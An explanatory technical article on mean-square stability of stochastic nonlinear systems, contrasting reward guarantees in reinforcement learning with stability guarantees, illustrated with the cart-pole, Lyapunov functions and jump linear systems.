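# Mean-square stability of stochastic nonlinear systems, and why a guarantee on reward is not a guarantee of stability for a learned controller

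## What is a learned controller, and what can be promised about it?

A controller is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state of a physical system. A thermostat, for example, switches a boiler on or off depending on the temperature. Engineers traditionally derive the rule from the system's equations of motion, whereas a learned controller is developed by trial and error, in simulation or on the machine itself. The usual approach is reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust the rule to collect more of a numerical reward. Users also need the system to settle at its target and stay there, a property control theorists call stability. When the motion is partly random, one precise version of this requirement is mean-square stability, which means that the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero. A guarantee on reward does not necessarily guarantee stability.

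### A cart that balances a pole

A standard test case in both control and reinforcement learning is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. Left alone, the pole falls over. The controller has to keep the pole upright and the cart near the middle of the track, and it can only push the cart left or right.

The state $x$ consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical and its angular velocity. The velocities are included because the angle alone doesn't show whether a leaning pole is falling or on its way back up. The target is $x = 0$, with the cart at rest in the middle and the pole upright and still. The push is the control $u$. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version in which $u$ is a horizontal force of −10, 0 or 10 newtons. Its runs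 start with the cart at most a metre from the centre and the other three numbers within 0.05 of zero. Whatever else moves the system, such as a draught or a motor that delivers slightly less force than it should, is part of the noise $w$.

Time advances in short steps, numbered $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ In their tutorial on the field, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the motion as

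$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k).$$

Here $f$ is the law of motion and $\pi$ is the controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. This controller uses feedback, which means that its action depends on the current state. A schedule of pushes fixed in advance would fail on this task because it could not correct for even a small tilt caused by a draught. With feedback, the state determines the push, and the push helps determine the next state. The system and its controller together form the closed loop, which runs without further decisions from outside.

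### From decision process to Markov chain

Reinforcement learning starts from the same system in different notation. For a fixed state $x$ and control $u$, the random noise $w$ makes the next state $f(x, u, w)$ random too, with distribution $P(x' \mid x, u)$. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, this distribution, a reward for each step and a discount factor. As Schoellig and colleagues point out, the two descriptions are equivalent. Most of the remaining difference is vocabulary. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the matching terms: the "environment" in reinforcement learning is the "plant" in control theory, the "agent" is the controller, and control theory uses costs instead of rewards.

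"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, what happens next does not depend on the earlier history. The cart and pole satisfy this assumption as long as the state includes all four numbers and the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it. If the controller saw only the two positions, or saw them through a poor camera, the problem would be partially observable, which is much harder.

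A controller may also choose at random. Then $\pi(u \mid x)$ is the probability of action $u$ in state $x$, and a learning algorithm usually wants some of this randomness so that it tries actions it would otherwise never see. Suppose that in some state the controller pushes right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. The next state then follows a mixture: 80% of the distribution for a right push and 20% of the distribution for a left push. In general, with finitely many actions,

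$$P_\pi(x' \mid x) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\, P(x' \mid x, u).$$

The action no longer appears on the left-hand side. With a fixed controller, the next state depends only on the current state and chance, so the closed loop is a Markov chain. Mathematicians had a theory of the long-run behaviour of Markov chains well before anyone trained a neural network as a controller.

The controller has to be fixed for the state alone to form a Markov chain with one unchanging transition rule. If the algorithm keeps learning while the cart runs, the control rule at step 1,000 depends on what happened in the previous 999 steps. A controller with a memory causes the same problem unless the memory is counted as part of the state.

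A Markov chain allows two views of the same motion. One follows a single run, which is random. The other follows the distribution of the state over many runs, and nothing about that is random: if $\mu_k$ is the density of the state at step $k$, then

$$\mu_{k+1}(x') = \int P_\pi(x' \mid x)\, \mu_k(x)\, dx.$$

Mean-square stability is a statement about the sequence $\mu_0, \mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$, since an expected squared distance is an average over $\mu_k$.

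### Cost, reward and how the learning works

To say which behaviour is better, the designer assigns a stage cost $c(x, u)$ to each step. A natural choice for the cart and pole is the squared distance from the target, $c = \|x\|^2$, perhaps with a charge for large pushes. Reward is the negative of cost, so $r = -c$. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

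$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k = -\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c(x_k, u_k).$$

*Reinforcement Learning* gives two uses for the discount. The first is to keep an infinite sum finite. If no single reward exceeds $M$ in size and $\gamma < 1$, the return cannot exceed $M/(1-\gamma)$. The second is to give earlier rewards more weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. We can also read $\gamma$ as a survival probability, as if the run had a chance $1 - \gamma$ of ending at every step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the expected life is then about 20 steps, or two seconds if a step takes a tenth of a second. This may be a fair description of a game that really does end, but for an engineer who wants a machine to run all day, the discount is mostly a mathematical convenience.

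The reward is a design decision, and the same task can have very different ones. A simple reward for the cart and pole is 1 for each step on which the pole is up and 0 otherwise. It gives nothing extra for keeping the cart near the centre. Schoellig and colleagues use a more carefully designed reward for the harder task of swinging a hanging pole up and then balancing it. Their reward is the product of three factors. The first is largest when the pole is upright, the second falls to zero as the cart reaches the end of its track, and the third favours a low angular velocity.

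Reinforcement learning searches for the controller with the highest expected return under a given reward. The controller has adjustable parameters $\theta$, which today are usually the weights of a neural network. The algorithm alternates between running the system and changing $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods use sampled runs to estimate a direction in which changing $\theta$ would raise the expected return, then take a small step in that direction. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and use its predictions to evaluate the actions of the first network, the actor.

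Neither method needs to know $f$, which looks surprising at first. The probability of a whole run is a product,

$$p(x_0) \prod_k \pi_\theta(u_k \mid x_k)\, P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k),$$

and only the factors $\pi_\theta$ contain $\theta$. Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $\theta$, and the law of motion drops out. What remains involves only the controller's own action probabilities, which the algorithm can compute, and the rewards it recorded. The expected return in *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) is an average of this kind, over all the runs that the Markov chain of the current controller can produce.

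Learned controllers can perform very well. In the swing-up example, Schoellig and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each available action so that the controller can take the best one. The trained controller swung the pole up quickly and balanced it near upright. During training, its performance was erratic and sometimes got worse for a while, partly because the algorithm kept inserting random actions to explore.

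### Stability without noise

The engineer's question is easiest to state without noise. The closed loop is then $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), 0)$, which we can write as $x_{k+1} = F(x_k)$. An equilibrium is a state $\bar{x}$ that the closed loop never leaves once it reaches it, so $F(\bar{x}) = \bar{x}$. We can change coordinates so that $\bar{x} = 0$.

Being an equilibrium is a weak property. A pole that stands exactly upright on a motionless cart is in equilibrium even with no controller at all, and the smallest disturbance brings it down. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) has the standard definitions of what is missing. The equilibrium is **stable** if for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

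$$\|x_0\| < \delta \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \|x_k\| < \epsilon \ \text{ for all } k.$$

The engineer first chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$, as strict as they like, and must then be able to find a set of starting points from which the system never exceeds it. The equilibrium is **asymptotically stable** if also $x_k \to 0$ from every starting point close enough to it.

A pole hanging from a clamped cart illustrates both definitions. Without friction, a small nudge makes the pole swing forever in a small arc, so the hanging position is stable but not asymptotically stable. With friction, the swings die out and the pole converges to the hanging position, which is then asymptotically stable. Convergence alone is not enough for asymptotic stability, because in some systems every run converges to the equilibrium, but some runs that start arbitrarily close to it first move far away. On a real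 track, a cart that moved that far might hit the buffers.

Both properties are local because they concern starts near the equilibrium. Global asymptotic stability requires that the equilibrium be stable and that every run converge to it, wherever the run starts. There can then be only one equilibrium, since a run that started at a second one would stay there. A controller that balances the pole near the top but applies no force when the pole hangs motionless makes the hanging position a second equilibrium, so it cannot be globally stabilising.

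Checking these definitions directly would mean following infinitely many runs for infinitely many steps. Aleksandr Lyapunov's direct method, from his dissertation of 1892, avoids this; *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) introduce it as a way to determine stability without solving the equations of motion. The idea is to find a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. Let $F$ be continuous, and let $V$ be a continuous function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state nearby. Write its change over one step as

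$$\Delta V(x) = V(F(x)) - V(x).$$

If $\Delta V(x) \le 0$ at every state near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable. If $\Delta V(x) < 0$ at every such state except the equilibrium itself, it is asymptotically stable. A $V$ of this kind is a Lyapunov function.

The function $V$ is like a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom. A state that starts low in the bowl can never climb, so it stays close to the equilibrium, which gives stability. For convergence, $V$ keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. If that limit were positive, the state would remain forever in a region away from the bottom, where by continuity each step lowers $V$ by at least some fixed amount. Enough such steps would push $V$ below zero, which is impossible, so the limit is zero and the state converges to the equilibrium.

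A scalar example takes one line. Let $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k$, a system whose distance from zero doubles at each step if nobody acts, and choose the controller $u_k = -1.5\,x_k$. The closed loop is $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$, and with $V(x) = x^2$,

$$\Delta V(x) = 0.25\,x^2 - x^2 = -0.75\,x^2 < 0 \quad \text{for } x \neq 0.$$

With the timid controller $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$ the closed loop is $x_{k+1} = 1.5\,x_k$, and $V$ rises at every step.

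The engineer has to find $V$, and a failed candidate does not show that the system is unstable, because another might work. The inequality must also hold at every state in the neighbourhood, and checking it requires $F$. A method that learns without a model has only sampled transitions, and Han and colleagues note that it would in principle have to try every pair of successive states. Noise can also raise $V$ on a single step, so the stochastic version of the method requires $V$ to decrease only in expectation.

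### Two kinds of promise

A guarantee about reward bounds a single number, for instance

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le B.$$

A stability guarantee describes where the state goes. Without noise, it consists of the two conditions above. The mean-square version includes the condition that $\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \to 0$ from every initial state in some ball around the equilibrium.

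Expected return and stability depend on different parts of the run. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the steps from the 500th onward carry less than 1% of the total weight in the discounted sum, but convergence depends only on what happens eventually, and no finite stretch of the run can settle it. Expected return also usually averages over a distribution of starting points, so good runs can offset bad ones, while stability must hold for each starting point separately. Finally, the discounted sum depends on the cost function the designer chose, which plays no part in the definition of stability.

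Reinforcement learning as usually practised offers no stability guarantee of its own. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of each family of learning-based methods in a table, and their entry for reinforcement learning without a model is "none intrinsic". *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) gives approximation error as one reason. In the noise-free, undiscounted problem it starts from, the exactly optimal controller makes the target asymptotically stable, but the learned controller is only a neural network's approximation of that controller, and nobody knows in advance how close the chosen network can come.

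Han and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated cart and pole with REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm. The stage cost was the distance of the state from the target, so it penalised the cart for drifting. In the runs they plot, the controller still failed to settle the cart's position, and the pole kept oscillating. This is one algorithm on one simulated task, and better tuning might have fixed it. They also give a reason not to rank controllers by return when judging stability, which is that a stable closed loop can still score worse than the best available controller.

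## What do mean-square and global mean-square stability require?

In the definition that Han and colleagues use, a closed loop is **mean-square stable** if there is some $b > 0$ such that

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 = 0 \quad \text{for every start } x_0 \text{ with } \|x_0\|^2 \le b.$$

The system is **globally mean-square stable** if the limit holds for every $b$. The expectation is over the noise and any randomness in the controller's actions, with the starting state fixed.

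The expected squared distance has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 = \big\|\mathbb{E}\,x_k\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big\|x_k - \mathbb{E}\,x_k\big\|^2.$$

So the average position has to reach the target, and the spread of the runs around that average has to shrink to zero too. A cart that stops a metre to the left of the target in half the runs and a metre to the right in the other half has an average position of zero but a mean square of 1.

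### Origins in jump linear systems

Han and colleagues cite *Markov Jump Linear Systems with switching transition rates* (Bolzern, Colaneri and De Nicolao, 2010) for this definition. A Markov jump linear system has several linear laws of motion, or modes, and a Markov chain determines which one applies at any time. For example, an aircraft with an actuator that fails at random and later recovers has one law for when the actuator works and another for when it has failed. The 2010 paper allows the laws and the jump rates to change from time to time, and proves mean-square stability if those changes are far enough apart. The notion is much older, and *Windows of opportunity for the stability of jump linear systems* (Porfiri, Jeter and Belykh, 2019) traces the study of moments in such systems back to 1954.

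*Almost sure stability of Markov jump linear systems* (Bolzern, Colaneri and De Nicolao, 2011) requires $\mathbb{E}\|x(t)\|^2 \to 0$ from any initial state and any initial distribution over the modes. The definition doesn't restrict the initial state to a ball because, in a linear system, doubling the initial state doubles the whole trajectory, so convergence from a small ball implies convergence from everywhere. Han and colleagues work with nonlinear systems, for which the local and global versions can differ.

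In a jump linear system, $x = 0$ is also an equilibrium in every mode, because every matrix maps zero to zero. The noise is multiplicative, so it scales with the state and vanishes at the equilibrium. A draught blowing on a cart and pole still disturbs them at the equilibrium, and the definition has very different consequences for noise of that kind.

Reinforcement learning papers also use a looser version of the definition, "stable in mean cost", which replaces the squared distance with the expected stage cost, so what it guarantees depends on the cost chosen. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the plain distance, and only for the part of the state that has to track a reference. Plain distance is a weaker test than squared distance. If each step multiplies $x$ by 1.5 or 0.25 with equal chance, the expected distance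 shrinks by 12.5% a step while the expected square grows by about 16%. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (Yao, Han and Yin, 2024) uses the squared tracking error, but averages over a distribution of starting states instead of requiring convergence from each one.

### A limit without a rate

The definition constrains only the limit, so convergence can be as slow as it likes. Consider the noise-free closed loop

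$$x_{k+1} = \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{1 + x_k^2}}, \qquad \text{for which} \qquad \frac{1}{x_{k+1}^2} = \frac{1}{x_k^2} + 1.$$

From $x_0 = 1$ this gives $x_k^2 = 1/(1+k)$. The squared distance takes 99 steps to reach 0.01 and 9,999 steps to reach 0.0001. The state converges to zero from every starting point, so the loop is globally mean-square stable.

The stronger, exponential form adds a rate. In discrete time, it requires constants $\alpha, \beta > 0$ with

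$$\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \le \alpha\, e^{-\beta k}\, \|x_0\|^2 \quad \text{for all } k.$$

Bolzern, Colaneri and De Nicolao (2014), in *Stochastic stability of Positive Markov Jump Linear Systems*, define it this way in continuous time, and for any power of the distance. For jump linear systems the extra requirement adds no restriction, since, as Porfiri and colleagues recall from earlier work, a moment that tends to zero does so exponentially. The slow loop above shows that this need not hold for nonlinear systems, which Han and colleagues consider, leaving exponential stability to future work.

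The plain definition also puts no bound on how far the state travels before it converges. The exponential form does, since the mean square can never exceed $\alpha\|x_0\|^2$, but $\alpha$ may be enormous. Take two coordinates with

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 100\,y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = 0.9\,y_k.$$

A run that starts at $x = 0$, $y = 1$ is 387 units from the target after nine steps and comes back only later, so $\alpha$ has to be at least 150,000. An engineer with a two-metre track would want to know how large $\alpha$ is, as well as that it exists.

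### Almost every run converges, and the mean square explodes

Return to the scalar system whose distance from zero doubles at each step if nobody acts, and give it an unreliable actuator:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + g_k u_k, \qquad g_k = 0.5 \text{ or } 1.5 \text{ with equal chance, independently at each step.}$$

With the controller $u_k = -x_k$, each step multiplies $x$ by 1.5 or 0.5. The average multiplier is 1, so the mean stays constant. The multiplier for $x^2$ is 2.25 or 0.25, which averages to 1.25, so the mean square grows by a quarter at each step.

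A typical run does something else entirely. Over 20 steps the median run has ten multiplications by 1.5 and ten by 0.5, which leaves it at $0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$ of its starting distance. By the law of large numbers, the share of 1.5s in a long run approaches one half with probability one, and the distance then shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ per step. So the run converges to zero almost surely, which means with probability one. From $x_0 = 1$:

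| Steps | Mean | Mean square | Median run | Runs closer to zero than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 87 | 0.056 | 87% |
| 50 | 1 | 70,000 | 0.00075 | 97% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 billion | 0.0000006 | 99.7% |

After 20 steps, about two thirds of the mean square comes from runs with at least 18 multiplications by 1.5, and only one run in 5,000 has that many. Someone who simulated 1,000 runs would see no such run about four times out of five, and would probably conclude that the mean square was much smaller than 87.

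Porfiri and colleagues give a more extreme example, with multipliers 15/8 and 3/8. Even the mean grows, by 12.5% a step, yet almost every run converges.

This controller causes the failure, not the actuator. With $u_k = -1.6\,x_k$, the multipliers become 1.2 and −0.4, their average square is $(1.44 + 0.16)/2 = 0.8$, and the loop is exponentially mean-square stable. Any gain strictly between 1.2 and 2 gives the same stability.

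### What follows from mean-square stability

Although convergence of almost every run does not give mean-square stability, there are useful implications in the other direction. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity is large by its mean. Applied to the squared distance, it gives, for any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(\|x_k\| \ge \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

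If the mean square tends to zero, so does the right-hand side. The state therefore converges to the target in probability, which means that at any late enough step it is very probably close to the target. For example, if the mean square is 0.0001, the chance that the state is 0.1 or more from the target is at most 1%.

That is a statement about one step at a time. To say something about a whole run, add the bounds over all steps. Under the exponential form the sum is finite:

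$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Pr\big(\|x_k\| \ge \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\alpha\,\|x_0\|^2}{\epsilon^2\,(1 - e^{-\beta})}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of steps the run spends at distance $\epsilon$ or more. If that expectation is finite, the number of steps is finite with probability one, so the run eventually stays within $\epsilon$. This is true for every $\epsilon$, so the run converges almost surely. The same sum bounds the chance that the run *ever* gets as far as $\epsilon$. With the gain of 1.6, $x_0 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, that chance is at most 5%.

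Without a rate, both conclusions can fail. For example, we can add a second coordinate $y$ to the slow loop from before. At each step, $y$ jumps to 1 with probability $x_k^2$ (or with certainty if $x_k^2 > 1$) and is 0 otherwise. The expected square of $y$ at the next step is at most $x_k^2$, which tends to zero, so the pair is globally mean-square stable. But from $x_0 = 0.01$ the chance of a jump at step $k$ is $1/(10{,}000 + k)$, and these chances add up to infinity. Since the jumps are independent, almost every run jumps infinitely often. Half of the runs jump within about 10,000 steps, even though they all start 0.01 from the target. Mean-square stability, as Han and colleagues define it, therefore doesn't guarantee that an individual run stays close to the target if it starts close enough, as the noise-free definition of stability does.

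### Noise that never stops

Now let the noise act everywhere, including at the equilibrium, as a draught does. Suppose the closed loop is $x_{k+1} = F(x_k) + w_k$, where $w_k$ has mean zero and is independent of $x_k$. The cross term in the square averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_{k+1}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|F(x_k)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|w_k\|^2 \ge \mathbb{E}\|w_k\|^2.$$

In the scalar system $x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k + w_k$, no controller can bring the mean square of the state below the variance of the noise $w_k$, so none makes the system mean-square stable. The controller $u_k = -2x_k$ reaches this minimum because it cancels the state completely, leaving $x_{k+1} = w_k$. With the weaker controller $u_k = -1.5\,x_k$, the mean square settles at 4/3 of the noise variance.

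For systems like these, the appropriate notion is mean-square boundedness. Schoellig and colleagues define it as

$$\limsup_{k \to \infty}\, \mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 < \infty.$$

This property is weak on its own, because a system with a long-run mean square of a million also satisfies it. An engineer needs to know how large the mean square is, and needs it to be small when the noise is small. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define a further property, in which the expected distance is at most the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that depends on the noise variance and vanishes with it. Han and colleagues' 2019 paper instead requires mean-square stability only when the disturbance is zero. For non-zero disturbances with finite total energy, it requires a bound on the total expected cost in terms of the total size of the disturbance. This bound does not cover a draught that never stops,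 because its total energy is infinite.

A controller can also supply the persistent noise itself. Han and colleagues' cart-and-pole controllers choose among three forces with a softmax, which exponentiates the network's three outputs and divides each exponential by the sum of all three. An exponential is never zero, so the controller has some probability of pushing even when the pole is upright and the cart is at rest. A 10-newton push lasting a fiftieth of a second changes the speed of a one-kilogram cart by 0.2 metres per second, ignoring the pole. As long as the controller samples its actions, the closed loop keeps receiving these pushes and cannot be mean-square stable in the strict sense.

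Taking the most probable action instead of sampling removes the randomness, but the controller still doesn't meet the definition. For the state to converge to zero, the 10-newton pushes must eventually stop, because each one moves a cart at rest by a fixed amount. The controller then applies no force, and the pole falls over from almost every state near the equilibrium. With three fixed forces, the best possible result is a small, persistent wobble. That may be perfectly acceptable on a real machine, but it is only mean-square boundedness with a small bound.

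### Why "local" is delicate

The ball in the definition restricts only where runs start, so a run that later leaves the ball still counts in the expectation.

With unbounded noise, even extremely rare escapes can make the mean square diverge. Suppose that $x_{k+1} = (0.5 + 0.3\,z_k)\,x_k$ while $|x_k| \le 1$, where $z_k$ is a standard normal variable, and that beyond $|x_k| = 1$ the actuator has reached its limit and the distance from zero doubles at every step. The mean square of the multiplier is $0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$, well below 1, so the system looks safe. From $x_0 = 0.1$, a run escapes on the first step only if $z_0$ exceeds about 31.7 or is even further from zero on the negative side. This has a probability of roughly $10^{-220}$, so nobody will ever observe it. But the squared distance of an escaped run quadruples at each step, so within 400 steps these runs alone contribute more than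 1 to the mean square, and their contribution keeps quadrupling. The mean square therefore tends to infinity from every start except zero, and no ball around zero, however small, satisfies the definition.

Escaped runs can break mean-square stability without diverging. For example, a controller may be able to balance a pole but not swing it back up. A fallen pole hangs $\pi$ radians from upright, which adds about 9.9 to the squared distance. If a proportion $p$ of runs ends up there permanently, the mean square cannot settle below about $9.9\,p$. When $p$ is one in a million, this is negligible in practice, but it is not zero, so the loop fails the definition. Clipping the squared distance at a fixed maximum would limit each escaped run's contribution but not remove it.

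Local mean-square stability therefore requires either noise that cannot carry a run out of the well-behaved region or a closed loop that also brings runs back from wherever the noise can take them. If neither holds, it is more accurate to make a statement with an explicit failure probability, such as "with probability at least $1 - p$ the run stays in the region and converges".

### What the square buys, and what it costs

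Specialists disagree about whether mean-square stability is the right criterion. Bolzern and colleagues report Kozin's 1969 objection that users care about the run they actually get, so theorists should study the convergence of runs directly. They agree that almost sure stability is closer to practical concerns. Porfiri and colleagues see no general consensus, but they call almost sure stability the most useful criterion in practice and mean-square stability the simplest to implement.

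The simplicity comes from algebra. If each step picks a matrix $H_j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the past, the matrix of second moments follows a linear recursion:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_{k+1}x_{k+1}^\top\big] = \sum_j p_j\, H_j\, \mathbb{E}\big[x_k x_k^\top\big]\, H_j^\top.$$

Whether the second moment tends to zero depends on the eigenvalues of one finite matrix. Ogura and Preciado (2015), in *Stability of Markov regenerative switched linear systems*, prove a similar exact matrix test for the $m$-th moment in a broader class of systems, provided that $m$ is even or the state never becomes negative. This condition makes sense because an even power of a coordinate is a polynomial that can be expanded, whereas an odd power of a distance involves an absolute value. Almost sure stability depends on the average logarithm of the size of a long product of random matrices. This average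 is easy to compute in one dimension but usually has no closed form in higher dimensions. Bolzern and colleagues describe randomised procedures that determine whether a system is almost surely stable, but only up to a chosen confidence level.

The exact test is worth having because intuition is poor here. Porfiri and colleagues switch at random between two matrices, each of which is stable on its own:

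$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0 \\ -1 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the system draws a new matrix at every step, it is barely mean-square stable. If it keeps each matrix for two or three steps, the mean square grows. If it keeps each matrix for four or more steps, it is mean-square stable again.

Bolzern and Colaneri note in conference slides that mean-square stability is equivalent to the convergence of any squared norm. The choice of norm therefore doesn't affect whether a system is mean-square stable, and neither does measuring the cart's position in feet.

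Mean-square stability excludes some closed loops whose runs almost all converge, like the one with multipliers 1.5 and 0.5. Criteria on higher moments exclude more. For jump linear systems, exponential stability of one moment implies exponential stability of every lower moment, and exponential stability of any moment implies almost sure stability. The unreliable actuator shows why the choice of criterion matters. With $u_k = -K x_k$, the multipliers are $2 - 0.5K$ and $2 - 1.5K$. In the table, the typical factor is the long-run factor per step by which the state's magnitude changes in almost every run, and a factor below 1 means that the corresponding quantity tends to zero.

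| Gain $K$ | Multipliers | Typical factor | Mean-square factor | Fourth-moment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 2.56 |
| 1.6 | 1.2 and −0.4 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 1.8 | 1.1 and −0.7 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0 and −4 | 0 | 8 | 128 |

By the almost sure criterion, $K = 4$ is superb, because half of the remaining runs land exactly on zero at every step and every run gets there with probability one. But after ten steps, one run in 1,024 has still not reached zero, and it is a million times further from the target than when it started. Few engineers would accept that controller. This weakens Kozin's objection considerably, because users care about how bad a run can be as well as about the run they get. The mean square takes the size of rare excursions into account, and the almost sure criterion does not. The fourth moment gives large excursions even more weight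 and favours $K = 1.8$ over $K = 1.6$, although a typical run converges more slowly at $K = 1.8$. No gain brings both multipliers below 1 in size, so no controller of this form makes every moment tend to zero.

The growing fourth moment at $K = 1.6$ makes mean-square stability hard to check by simulation, because the squared distance varies so much from run to run. The true mean square after 20 steps is about 1% of its starting value, and estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about two million runs.

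## How is mean-square stability proved when the system is known?

If the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise are known, a finite calculation gives the mean square of a linear system exactly, so there is no need to estimate it from two million runs. For a nonlinear system, a suitable Lyapunov function proves mean-square stability, but there is no general method for finding one. The same algebra shows that some systems cannot be stabilized in mean square by any controller, learned or not.

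### Linear systems with multiplicative noise

Suppose the closed loop is linear and random terms disturb its coefficients:

$$x_{k+1} = \Big(A_0 + \sum_i w_{k,i} A_i\Big) x_k.$$

The matrix $A_0$ describes the average motion, with the controller included. Each $w_{k,i}$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$ and is independent of the other terms and of the past. The matrix $A_i$ determines which coefficients $w_{k,i}$ disturbs.

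The calculation tracks the second-moment matrix $X_k = \mathbb{E}[x_k x_k^\top]$. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each coordinate, so the diagonal entries add up to $\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2$. Now multiply out $x_{k+1}x_{k+1}^\top$ and take expectations. Every cross term contains either a single $w_{k,i}$ or a product of two different ones. These have mean zero and are independent of $x_k$, so the cross terms vanish and leave

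$$X_{k+1} = A_0 X_k A_0^\top + \sum_i \sigma_i^2 A_i X_k A_i^\top.$$

There is no randomness left in this recursion, and it is linear in $X_k$. To see it as an ordinary matrix multiplication, stack the columns of $X_k$ into one long vector, $\mathrm{vec}\,X_k$. The Kronecker product $A \otimes A$ is the matrix of all products of two entries of $A$, arranged so that $\mathrm{vec}(AXA^\top) = (A \otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}\,X$. Hence

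$$\mathrm{vec}\,X_{k+1} = M\, \mathrm{vec}\,X_k, \qquad M = A_0 \otimes A_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, A_i \otimes A_i.$$

The loop is mean-square stable exactly when the spectral radius of $M$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. If it is, the powers of $M$ tend to zero, and so does $X_k$. To prove the converse, we assume the loop is mean-square stable and run it from two starts $x_0$ and $y_0$ with the same noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no entry of $\mathbb{E}[x_k y_k^\top]$ exceeds $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2\, \mathbb{E}\|y_k\|^2}$ in absolute value, so the matrix tends to zero. It follows the same recursion as $X_k$, starting from $x_0 y_0^\top$, and matrices of that form span all square matrices. So $M^k$ tends to zero, which is only possible if the spectral radius is below 1. The powers of such a matrix shrink geometrically, so mean-square stability is always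 exponential for these systems.

For one coordinate the test is just $a_0^2 + \sigma^2 < 1$. With $a_0 = 0.9$, the system tolerates a standard deviation of up to 0.44. Two coordinates can be far more fragile. Take

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + y_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = 0.9\,y_k + \sigma z_k x_k,$$

where $z_k$ has mean zero and variance 1. Both eigenvalues of the average matrix are still 0.9. The three second moments $\mathbb{E}x^2$, $\mathbb{E}xy$ and $\mathbb{E}y^2$ follow the recursion with the matrix

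$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.81 & 1.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.81 & 0.9 \\ \sigma^2 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose largest eigenvalue reaches 1 at $\sigma^2 = 0.0038$, or $\sigma \approx 0.062$. The noise closes a loop that the average matrix leaves open: $x$ disturbs $y$, and $y$ feeds back into $x$ at full strength. Nobody would find this by looking at the eigenvalues of the average matrix.

There is an equivalent test in terms of a Lyapunov function. Choose any positive definite matrix $Q$, meaning that $x^\top Q x > 0$ for every $x \neq 0$, and look for a positive definite $P$ with

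$$A_0^\top P A_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i^2 A_i^\top P A_i - P = -Q.$$

With $V(x) = x^\top P x$, this equation means that $\mathbb{E}[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] = V(x_k) - x_k^\top Q x_k$, so $V$ falls in expectation at every state except zero. A solution exists exactly when the loop is mean-square stable. If the loop is stable, the sum

$$x_0^\top P x_0 = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} x_k^\top Q x_k$$

converges and defines a $P$ that solves the equation. If a solution exists, $V$ shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, and $\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2$ goes to zero with it. The equation is linear in the entries of $P$. For the four-dimensional state of a cart and pole, the symmetry of $P$ leaves ten unknowns.

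Zhang and Jia (2025), in *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method*, use the continuous-time counterpart for noise that scales with both the state and the control. In their notation the controller is $u = Kx$, the average motion is $A + BK$ and the noise multiplies $C + DK$. The gain $K$ is stabilising in mean square exactly when some positive definite $P$ makes

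$$(A+BK)^\top P + P(A+BK) + (C+DK)^\top P\,(C+DK)$$

negative definite. The noise contributes only the last term, which is never negative, so it can only make the condition harder to meet. The average system must therefore be stable by itself, and the same is true in discrete time. Under the almost sure criterion noise can help, as it did with Porfiri and colleagues' multipliers 15/8 and 3/8, whose average is above 1.

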